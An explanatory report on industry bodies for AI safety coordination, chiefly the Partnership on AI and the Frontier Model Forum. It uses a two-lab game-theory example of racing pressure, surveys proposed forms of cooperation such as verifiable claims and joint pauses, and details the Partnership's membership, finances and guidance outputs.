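# Industry coordination bodies for AI safety, from the Partnership on AI to the Frontier Model Forum

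## Why would rival AI companies cooperate on safety at all?

Industry coordination bodies for AI safety are organisations through which competing artificial intelligence (AI) companies work together to make AI safe. Safety here means preventing accidents, deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over a system. The two most important bodies are the Partnership on AI ("the Partnership") and the Frontier Model Forum ("the Forum"). The Partnership is a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016 and that civil society groups and universities later joined. The Forum is an industry-funded non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. It deals with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. People in the field call the companies that build them frontier labs, or simply labs.

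The labs compete for customers, researchers and computer chips, so it is not obvious why they would help one another. The usual explanation starts from racing pressure, the incentive to spend less time or money on safety because a rival may get ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave an early account of it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three worked at OpenAI. Careful development takes staff, computing power and time, since a careful lab holds back a release until it has tested the system and sometimes drops a project altogether. Delay can let a rival get there first, and the first lab to build a system can keep its methods secret, win customers who then find it a nuisance to switch, and take scarce hardware and talent before others do.

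Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible reason, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulators, courts and customers penalize a drug company for an unsafe product. They judged these forces weaker in AI because buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay. There was also little AI law in 2019. That has partly changed. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) cited measures in California, New York and the European Union that start to require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, though this is still less than requiring a particular level of safety.

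### A race between two labs

A small example shows how racing pressure works. Labs A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between "careful" (finish the safety tests) and "fast" (cut them short). Each lab then gets points, which stand for everything it wants, including profit, reputation and avoiding a disaster.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
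| **A is fast** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is careful, A earns 6 by being careful and 8 by going fast. If B goes fast, A earns 1 by being careful and 3 by going fast. Going fast earns A 2 more points in either case, and the same holds for B. Both labs therefore go fast and earn 3 each, although each would earn 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues use the broader term "collective action problem".

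Trusting B does not give A a reason to be careful. If A believes that B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p* to A, and going fast is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 5*p*. Going fast is worth 2 more whatever *p* is, so a lab goes fast even when it is certain that its rival will be careful.

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters, above all that 8 is more than 6. Askell and colleagues concede that this ordering may not hold. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some scholars think entering late is often better. If so, speed is worth less and the dilemma weakens or disappears.

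However, people inside the labs describe something like the example. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its models' abilities far outran safety research, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A lab that kept such a commitment would be like the one in the example that earns 1 while its rival earns 8. A company that loosens a rule has an obvious motive to blame its rivals. That motive is a weaker explanation for Pacing the Frontier (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing everyone together.

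### What a penalty changes

Now suppose that any lab that goes fast incurs a penalty of 3. Going fast against a careful rival then earns 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than the 6 from being careful. Going fast against a fast rival earns 3 − 3 = 0, which is less than the 1 from being careful. Each lab therefore does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Any penalty above 2 has this effect, because a lab gains 2 by going fast. If the penalty works, both labs are careful, so neither is penalized and each earns 6.

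Such a penalty requires labs to agree on what "careful" means, including which tests to run, how thorough they must be, and before which step to run them. Otherwise nobody can say who committed a breach. Breaches must also be detectable, and much of what a lab does is hidden from its rivals. If only half of breaches are detected, the penalty has to exceed 4, because a lab will discount it by the chance of not being caught.

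Finally, someone has to enforce the rules. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of self-regulation, in which an industry sets its own rules. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They suggest this may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions.

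A softer route is to change the other numbers in the table. Suppose customers turn away from a lab known to cut corners, so that a lone fast lab earns 5 instead of 8. Being careful is now the better reply to a careful rival (6 against 5), while going fast is still the better reply to a fast one (3 against 1). The choice therefore depends on trust, and a lab should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two thirds. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation. One is trust, and the other four are changes in the value of each outcome.

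The Partnership and the Forum cannot punish anyone, but they can still give each lab reason to believe that the others are being careful. That may be enough for cooperation in the softer game, but it changes nothing in the original one.

### What the example leaves out

Real labs make this choice repeatedly. Suppose each lab stays careful until it sees the other go fast, and then goes fast for good. A lab that goes fast first gains 2 points once and loses 3 in every later round, so it gains nothing overall if it values the next round at least 40 percent as much as the present one. If the rival needs an extra round to notice, the figure rises to about 63 percent. Repetition can therefore deter breaches as a penalty would, provided that breaches are detected quickly and enough rounds remain. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single choice.

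In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low and hold back, even without government orders, when it is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to maintain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities before release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

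Experimental evidence is thin, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a repeated race in pairs. In each round, a player took either a safe step of length 1 or an unsafe step of length 1.5. Unsafe steps also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback on winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had expected a higher maximum to make players more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Players were more likely to take an unsafe step when the other player had just taken one, and falling behind also tended to make them more likely to do so.

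The effect of the rival's last move was more robust than the effect of race position, which reached statistical significance in only some versions of the analysis. Both effects came from exploratory analyses the researchers ran after their planned tests had failed, and the players were not running companies. Still, the result fits the idea that labs watch each other more closely than they watch the danger.

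Adding labs increases the total risk in at least one model. *Humans Are More Diverse* extends the same experimental game to more than two companies, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives starker figures. In its model, three competing labs pass through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The total risk is 75.0 percent under racing and 4.1 percent under coordination. Requiring every lab to devote a 25 percent share to safety lowers the racing figure only to 53.6 percent. These numbers depend heavily on how the model is set up, including an assumption that racing labs put half their computing power into research. The general finding that total risk rises as labs join, in the cases the paper calculates, is more believable than the exact figures.

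Adding a third lab also makes it possible for a competitor to stay outside the agreement. If the same penalty of 3 binds lab A but not a fast rival, A's best choice is to be careful and earn 1. A would have earned 3 if it had stayed outside too. An agreement that leaves out a serious competitor therefore gives its members a reason to leave.

The outsider may be in another country, and governments have races of their own, which companies cannot resolve among themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that states face the same dilemma over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. It argues that racing makes the other side more likely to race and raises the risk for everyone, so a state that took proper account of these effects might find racing against its own interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*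 (2026) predicts that if states raced anyway, safety research would get less time and money, secrecy would increase, and the United States and China would find it harder to cooperate even on essential safety work.

The example also assumes that both labs know the payoffs. In practice, labs do not know how dangerous their models are, and they may disagree about it. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological weapons risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials gave unclear results, and more powerful models were out before the trials ended. Anthropic concluded that it had a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act because it was uncertain about the risk itself. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab that believes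 the risk is low and a lab that believes it is high would disagree about whether restraint is worthwhile.

### What counts as an industry coordination body

In this report, an industry coordination body is a standing organisation that competing companies set up or fund to work out common practices, share information or pay for joint work. The founders' joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, called the Forum "a new industry body". Members need not all be companies. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023, and its first members and collaborators included universities, NASA and the Partnership on AI.

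In a government pledge, each company makes its promise to a government, and the companies need not build their own organisation. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. A contract between two companies binds only those two, and a court can enforce it. A coordination body usually has more members and much less power to compel them.

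Technical standards organisations, which write specifications that anyone may adopt, are harder to classify. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2021) announced itself as a standards group, which describes it better than the definition above. MLCommons is also a borderline case. Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020) presented it as an engineering consortium that would build shared tests and datasets, and MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles* dates its working group on AI risk only to November 2023. Both appear below because technology companies, some of them direct rivals, founded them to do common work that bears on safety. The table follows Kalray (2020), a chip company that joined at the start, for the founding board of MLCommons, and Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, for the Partnership.

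| Founded | Body | Founders | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2016 | Partnership on AI | Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | Advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices on its challenges |
| 3 December 2020 | MLCommons | More than 30 companies and academic groups, with Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia on the founding board | Speed up machine learning through shared benchmarks, public datasets and best practices |
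| 22 February 2021 | Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity | Adobe, Arm, BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Truepic | Develop an open standard for tracing the origin and history of media content |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Ensure safe and responsible development of frontier models |
| December 2023 | AI Alliance | IBM and Meta, with over 50 founding members and collaborators | Support open innovation and open science in AI |

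## What forms of cooperation between labs had been proposed?

Researchers were proposing ways for AI developers to cooperate three years before the Partnership existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can get ahead by dropping safety precautions, and the chance of a disaster depends on which precautions the winner kept. The teams also feel some degree of enmity towards each other, and at full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

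Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams, sharing technologies or discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. These steps could reduce enmity, which lowers the risk of disaster in their model, and merging also leaves fewer competitors. Teams on better terms could then agree to take more precautions than each would choose alone. If dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible lead in skill, and no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the model gives a 50 percent risk of disaster at full enmity with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team risk to zero and the five-team risk to 60 percent. The model is too simple for these numbers to be forecasts.

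In the 2013 model, openness can increase risk, contrary to the usual advice. If two fully hostile teams each learn their own level of skill, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, probably because their firms can respond to each other over time. The teams in the 2013 model choose once and have no agreement to police, so information affects only how hard they race. News about capabilities is therefore safer to share among labs that already have some agreement.

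### From a principle to a promise

By 2017 many AI researchers were willing to endorse cooperation in general terms. That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, developed the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* around a conference. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed them. Principle 4 states that researchers and developers should foster a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency. Principle 5 reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

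Neither principle specifies a safety standard, a way to detect corner-cutting or a consequence for it. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) attributed the race to the money, prestige and market power that come with being first. Signing the principles does not change these incentives, and at most shows each lab that the others say they share its concern.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also expected to publish less of its AI research for safety and security reasons, but to share more of its research on safety, policy and standards.

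The promise to step aside would matter most to a careful rival in the lead. In the two-lab example, a careful lab earns only 1 if its rival goes fast. A lab that believed OpenAI's promise could finish its tests without fearing that OpenAI would go fast. However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was safety-conscious and how close it was to success. The promise also applied only to OpenAI, so a careful leader would still have to worry that other labs would go fast.

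In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the Charter clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure intended to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), left the clause out of *Our principles*. He instead expected periods when the company would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The documents don't go that far, since the Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026 with the clause included. But a rival can rely much less on the newer text, because it has no trigger and no promise to stop competing.

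### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make a lab more willing to cooperate on safety. Labs could still compete over research and products. Four of the factors correspond to the four payoffs lab A can receive in the two-lab example, and the fifth corresponds to *p*, A's estimate of the chance that B will be careful.

| Factor | What changes for lab A | Effect if nothing else changes |
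|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | None, since going fast still earns 2 more |
| Shared upside | The 6 for both being careful rises | Above 8, being careful is the better reply to a careful rival |
| Low exposure | The 1 for being careful alone rises | Above 3, being careful is the better reply to a fast rival |
| Low advantage | The 8 for going fast alone falls | Below 6, being careful is the better reply to a careful rival |
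| Shared downside | The 3 for both going fast falls | Below 1, being careful is the better reply to a fast rival |

A single change is seldom enough to make A careful whatever B does. More shared upside or less advantage affects A's choice only when B is careful, while less exposure or a worse shared downside affects it only when B is fast, so A's choice has to change in both cases. The penalty of 3 in the earlier example worked because it reduced the payoffs of 8 and 3 together.

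Partial changes to the payoffs can still make trust useful. In the softer game, where customers turned away from a lone fast lab, *p* had to be above two thirds. If being careful alone then also earned 2.5 instead of 1, A would need less trust because it would risk losing only half a point to gain 1, and *p* would have to exceed only one third.

Reducing exposure can also backfire. Suppose being careful alone earns 4 and the other three payoffs stay the same as in the original game. A now prefers to be careful if B goes fast (4 against 3) but to go fast if B is careful (8 against 6), so trusting B more makes A less careful. Askell and colleagues acknowledge in a note that trust has this effect in some games, so building trust is not always a safe first step.

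The factors influence one another. A lab that shows evidence of caution gives its rivals more reason to trust it, and they may do the same. Distrust can spread the same way. A close race makes cooperation harder because cutting corners is more likely to decide who wins. Disagreement about the danger also makes it harder, since a lab that thinks the risk is small sees little reason to slow down, and its more cautious rivals expect it to go fast.

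Askell and colleagues admit that the choice between "careful" and "fast" is a simplification. Labs spend varying amounts on safety, and one may spend too little without realising it.

### Four strategies for the labs

Askell and colleagues used the factors to recommend four strategies. One is to correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that safety risks can be ignored or that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. If a lab thinks going fast alone is worth 8, when accidents and lost customers would make it worth 5, accurate information may change its choice, but it won't change the choice of a lab that already understands its payoffs. They also warn against needlessly hostile talk about AI development, because labs that expect a race are more likely to start one.

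They also want labs to work together on research and engineering problems, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement), common benchmarks, datasets for safety research and defences against the misuse of synthetic media. Such work could change the incentive to race without any enforcement. If it cut the cost of careful development enough to add 2.5 points to a careful lab's payoff in the example, that lab would get 8.5 instead of 6, or 3.5 instead of 1. Being careful would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. But the benefit has to go mainly to careful labs, because a tool that helps everyone build faster raises all four payoffs and leaves the dilemma unchanged.

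Cooperation between labs also has practical obstacles. Research code and data are often hard to separate from product plans, and sharing them can create security problems. Labs must also comply with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

Labs could also open more of the development process to outside oversight by explaining their release decisions, letting outsiders visit, or paying people to report flaws. Askell and colleagues do not recommend complete openness, because private data and easily misused systems should stay closed. They suggest that labs open up in small steps, so that no lab gains much by backing out at any step.

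The last strategy is to reward labs for high safety standards or punish them for low ones. Rewards could include praise, money or early access to the newest computing hardware, and punishments could include public criticism or legal penalties. Askell and colleagues think well-designed incentives could improve all five factors at once, so in theory this is the strongest of their strategies. It also depends most on people outside the labs, such as governments that can impose fines and customers who can refuse to buy.

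These proposals were largely theoretical. In 2019, Askell and colleagues described active research collaboration between AI institutions as fairly limited, so they had little evidence from AI about whether the strategies would work. They called the four strategies "robustly desirable" because each should help with at least one factor and is unlikely to do much harm to the others.

### Making safety claims checkable

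Openness builds little trust if nobody can check what a lab says. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield addressed this problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a longer report written with dozens of other contributors, some from Google, universities and the Partnership. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough to be checked against evidence and proved wrong. Among other things, they hoped to work out how a developer could verify that its competitors would follow best practices instead of cutting corners. Without such evidence, they argued, a race to the bottom could start or get worse.

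Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations: four on institutions, three on software and three on hardware. The most relevant to cooperation between labs concerns third-party assessment, where people outside a company check its models or safety practices. An assessor can examine trade secrets and dangerous systems without showing them to rivals. They recommended only that a coalition set up a task force to research how to conduct and fund such checks. They left open whether the assessed company, the larger labs or taxpayers should pay, and they wanted private assessment to complement government regulation.

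Brundage and colleagues also recommended that labs run red-team exercises and share their tools and methods. In these exercises, people imitate attackers to find a system's flaws. A professional community drawn from several organisations could spread the cost and help smaller developers, but it could also lead everyone to test in the same way and miss the same flaws.

Sharing reports of incidents, meaning cases where an AI system caused or could have caused harm, raises a small version of the two-lab problem. The lab that reports an incident risks its reputation, while every other lab can learn from the report without taking that risk. Brundage and colleagues proposed that a neutral organisation collect the reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the names. This would reduce the risk to the reporting lab, although somebody would still have to show that a lab was reporting everything.

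In one of their hardware recommendations, Brundage and colleagues called for at least one lab to measure in detail the computing power used in a single project. If such measurements became standard, an assessor could compare a lab's total computing power with the amount reported for a project and ask about the rest. This would be especially useful if labs had agreed to stop a certain kind of training, because hidden training would still use chips.

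Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that better evidence has limits. A lab can show that a model passed a particular test much more easily than it can show that the model is safe. Customers and officials may never ask for the evidence, and people harmed by an AI system may lack the power to get a false claim corrected. Brundage and colleagues concluded that regulation would be necessary.

Competing labs can also test each other's models directly. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported negotiations over such an arrangement. A rival has the skill and motive to find flaws, but its commercial interest in the result makes it less neutral than an outside assessor.

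### Holding back together

A more demanding proposal was for labs to slow down or stop together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed. Asking every lab to pause is fairer than asking one to fall behind alone, but each lab would still be tempted to continue while the others paused.

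Arms control is the closest precedent that Brundage and colleagues discuss. No higher authority enforces arms treaties, so compliance depends on the threat that if one state breaks the treaty, others will too. Such treaties are more likely to succeed when the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, when states can verify compliance, when few states need to take part, and when the weapon seems more horrible than useful. Treaties can fail even when states want restraint. At the start of the twentieth century, states wanted to limit submarines and poison gas, but the limits failed in wartime.

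By these standards, the one clear advantage of a pause among frontier labs is that few companies need to take part. The other conditions are harder to meet. It is difficult to judge whether a model will be "more powerful than GPT-4" before it has been trained and tested. Labs would also need a way to detect hidden training, and they would have to agree that the danger outweighs the commercial value of continuing. Anthropic's uncertainty about its own biological weapons tests suggests how hard it could be to reach that agreement.

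A pause can also depend on an event instead of a date. For example, labs might agree to stop when any of their models shows a specified dangerous ability. They would have to decide in advance which test counts, who tells the other labs, which work stops and what evidence would allow it to restart, and each decision affects how much a lab could lose. A trigger that is too sensitive would stop useful work for little reason, while a vague one would let each lab decide that its own model had not met it.

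Such ideas were still being discussed in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). That month, four consumers sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

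### Six forms of cooperation

These proposals overlap, but they involve six different things that a company might do.

| Form | What it asks of a company | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Endorse a public statement | What labs believe about one another, though the evidence is weak |
| Common standards | Agree on tests and safeguards, then apply them even when they delay a release | Whether anyone can recognise a breach |
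| Information sharing | Tell rivals about incidents, flaws and safety methods, including embarrassing ones | Trust, and the cost of being careful |
| Pooled safety research | Contribute money, staff, data or computing power to work that rivals can use | The cost of being careful |
| Outside or mutual checking | Let assessors or rivals examine models and practices, and accept unwelcome findings | Trust, and the chance that a breach comes to light |
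| Conditional restraint | Slow, pause or hold back a model if rivals do the same | The gain from going fast, if labs can detect and answer a breach |

OpenAI's promise to step aside fits the last form imperfectly because it depended on a rival being careful and close to success, not on the rival also slowing down. It still belongs there because it would have required OpenAI to give up its place in the race, which none of the other five forms involves.

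Conditional restraint is the most direct way to change the incentive to race, but like the penalty in the two-lab example, it needs a common standard, a way to detect breaches and a response that makes cheating unprofitable. Without these, a promise to pause is little more binding than a shared principle.

Pooled research is different because it could work without any promise to hold back. If it reduces the burden of safety work enough, a lab has a commercial reason to be careful even when it distrusts its rivals. Safety tests that take a week instead of a month shorten the delay, but that may not be enough if a week's lead is very valuable. Information sharing can also encourage care when it saves labs from repeating one another's mistakes, but it discourages care if it mainly shows them how close their rivals are.

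Standards, and checks on whether labs meet them, can also help without a pause agreement. Customers, insurers and regulators could use the results of these checks to reward careful labs or penalize careless ones, giving labs more reason to be careful or less reason to rush. The labs would have to publish enough for these outsiders to tell which labs are careful. Results shared only among the labs may build trust between them, but wouldn't help customers choose a lab.

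## What did the Partnership on AI do?

The Partnership, the earliest of these bodies, mainly wrote voluntary principles and guidance for companies. Its six founding companies announced it in September 2016. They included Facebook (now Meta), Google, and DeepMind, a London lab that Google already owned. The first co-chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind (Conn, *Partnership on AI*, 2016).

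According to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, the founders pledged several years of funding without disclosing the amount and wanted the new non-profit to be "fiercely independent". Parloff (2016) wrote in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that they did not intend to use it to lobby.

They also published eight tenets, which the Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reprints. Most are broad aims, such as benefiting as many people as possible, listening to the public, and making AI systems that people can understand. One is that AI research should be accountable to a wide range of people. The last is about relations between rivals and calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness among AI scientists and engineers". Like the Asilomar principles, which came a few months later, the tenets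 set no tests or penalties.

### Who joined and who sits on the board

Apple joined as a founding member in January 2017, according to History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he led Anthropic, represented OpenAI on the board that year. The Partnership's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, list him as a director for 2017 but not for 2018. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* reported that a larger group of companies and non-profits joined in May 2017, including organisations that work on privacy and human rights.

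Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined later and then left. The Partnership's lists for 2023, 2024 and 2025 include a few research centres with Chinese ties but no Chinese company that builds frontier models. The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. Even a binding agreement among the partners would therefore have left out serious competitors.

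Companies are a small minority of the Partnership on AI's members. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists 119 partners: 74 from civil society, 26 from academia and 19 from industry.

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require its board to have as many directors from non-profit organisations as from companies, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. At the start there were six of each, with Google and DeepMind taking turns in one company seat. The Partnership later changed its bylaws to let the board grow to 18 and companies other than the founders hold seats, as it announced in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*.

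The Partnership's board was evenly split between companies and other organizations in 2023 only if OpenAI counts as a non-profit. Its 2023 report names 14 directors. Seven worked for Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, one worked for OpenAI, and six came from elsewhere. The report lists OpenAI under civil society. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, but OpenAI also sold access to its models, competing with Google and others on the company side.

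Directors approve the overall research plan and strategy, but they do not decide what a project concludes. This protects the staff from a company that dislikes a finding. A company can therefore have a director on the board without having agreed to the guidance that the staff publish.

Organisations apply to join the Partnership, and its board approves or rejects them. Member companies must make a charitable contribution every year. The Partnership's governance page mentions no duty for members to adopt the guidance, report on compliance or let anyone inspect a model.

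### Who pays

The tax filings give the Partnership's finances from 2017 to 2024, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The Partnership saved most of its early income and then ran a deficit for five years. Between the end of 2018 and the end of 2023, it used up $7.3 million, a little over half of its net assets.

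The Partnership on AI's annual reports separate company money from foundation money, which its financial summaries do not. According to the 2024 report, companies provided 80 percent of income that year. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) gives total income of $9,023,889 for 2024, so the company share was about $7.2 million.

In 2025 the company share fell to 53 percent, and philanthropy supplied the other 47 percent. The Partnership's 2025 report gives no dollar total, so companies may have given less, foundations may have given more, or both. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists a $750,000 grant made in 2025 for a little over three years. The Ford Foundation's *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society* records $550,000 given in two stages between 2023 and 2025.

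The main company donations are not tied to specific projects, which makes it harder for a donor to influence a particular project. But any of the large donors can stop giving, and the Partnership has less than a year's spending in reserve, so it would struggle if several of them left at once.

### What it produced

Seven of the Partnership's outputs are set out below by the form of cooperation they come closest to.

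| Output | What it asked for | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Report on risk-assessment tools in criminal justice (2019) | Courts and officials should hold these tools to minimum standards | Common standards, aimed at governments |
| SafeLife test environment | Nothing, since researchers were free to use it or not | Pooled safety research |
| AI Incident Database (2020) | People should submit accounts of AI failures | Information sharing |
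| ABOUT ML (reference document, 2021) | Developers should document how they built a machine-learning system | Common standards |
| Publication norms (2021) | Researchers should consider possible harm before they publish | Common standards |
| Synthetic media framework (February 2023) | Companies should seek consent and disclose AI-generated media, and supporters should publish a case study | Common standards, with some information sharing |
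| Guidance on deploying foundation models (October 2023) | Model providers should match their safeguards to the type of model and release | Common standards |

The criminal justice report was about software that estimates, for example, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The Partnership returned to the subject in 2020 with a paper on why officials should not use PATTERN, a tool for scoring federal prisoners that the Partnership considered racially biased. This was an unusually firm position on a system already in use, but PATTERN was a government tool, so opposing it did not require the founding companies to change their own products. The Partnership lists the paper in *Progress Through Partnership*, a timeline of its first ten years.

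SafeLife was the most technical of the seven. It is a set of simple simulated worlds in which researchers can test whether a learning system finishes its task without needlessly damaging its surroundings. A shared test can make it easier for labs to be careful, because each lab does not have to build its own. But SafeLife does not appear in the ten-year timeline, which suggests that the Partnership does not count it among its main achievements.

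The AI Incident Database has lasted longer. According to the Partnership's timeline, it holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. Unlike the confidential reporting that Brundage and colleagues had proposed, the database relies on public accounts, many of them from the press, so a lab cannot keep an embarrassing story out. But labs learn little from it that was not already public, and it misses dangerous results from internal tests that labs keep private. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often AI fails, since several reports can describe one incident and newspapers cover some failures far more than others.

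ABOUT ML had more visible influence on governments than on frontier labs. The White House cited the project in its AI Bill of Rights. The three organisations that piloted it in 2022 were the UN's humanitarian affairs office, the financial software company Intuit and a company called Biologit. None of them was competing to build frontier models, so the pilots could test whether the documentation was practical, but not whether a lab racing its competitors would take the time to complete it.

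Meta cited the Partnership's publication norms when it released its language model OPT-175B in 2022. This suggests that Meta's researchers knew the guidance and wanted readers to know that they did, but it is weak evidence that the guidance changed what Meta released or when.

The clearest case of rivals accepting the same standard was on working conditions for the people who label data and rate answers to train AI models. The Partnership published guidance in 2021 on how companies should source this work, and DeepMind adopted it the next year. OpenAI made a similar commitment for its work on GPT-4, according to the Partnership's 2023 report. Better treatment of workers can cost money, so this may have been a real concession. But it would not have made either lab spend longer looking for dangerous abilities in a model.

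### The synthetic media framework

Synthetic media means images, sound or video that AI has generated or altered. More than 50 organisations helped develop the framework, and ten supported it at its launch in February 2023. Eighteen had signed by the time of the 2023 report, including the BBC, Google, Meta and TikTok. The framework addresses companies that build the tools, people who create media with them, and platforms and publishers that distribute the results.

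Besides signing, supporters had to provide case studies, which the Partnership's 2024 report calls "a requirement" of support. The report counts 16, from Adobe, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, including one by the Partnership itself. The first set examined transparency, consent and the line between harmful and responsible uses. The second was about telling audiences directly, with a label or another signal, that AI had made or changed something. The Partnership then drew policy recommendations from the cases.

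These case studies are better evidence of use than a citation or an endorsement, because each supporter had to describe what it did in a real situation, though they are self-reported. The requirement also wasn't very strict about timing. Google was already a supporter in 2023, but its case study came out in the final round in 2025, along with those of two civil society groups, Meedan and Code for Africa.

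The framework has also stopped spreading, at least by the Partnership's own count. *AI & Human Connection*, a Partnership page updated in late 2026, still puts the number of adopters at 18.

### The guidance on deploying foundation models

Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and they include frontier models. This guidance was therefore the closest the Partnership came to addressing the risks that the Forum later worked on. After the chatbot launches of 2022 and early 2023, the Partnership held a first workshop in April 2023, set up a working group in July and published the guidance in October.

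More than 50 organisations took part. By the end of the year the guidance had more than ten endorsements, and three partners had cited it in their own work. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta and was vice-chair of the Partnership's board, praised it as a framework for releasing models openly. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who sat on the steering committee for the Partnership's safety work, called it a critical contribution "to public discussion", but neither statement committed anyone to a particular test.

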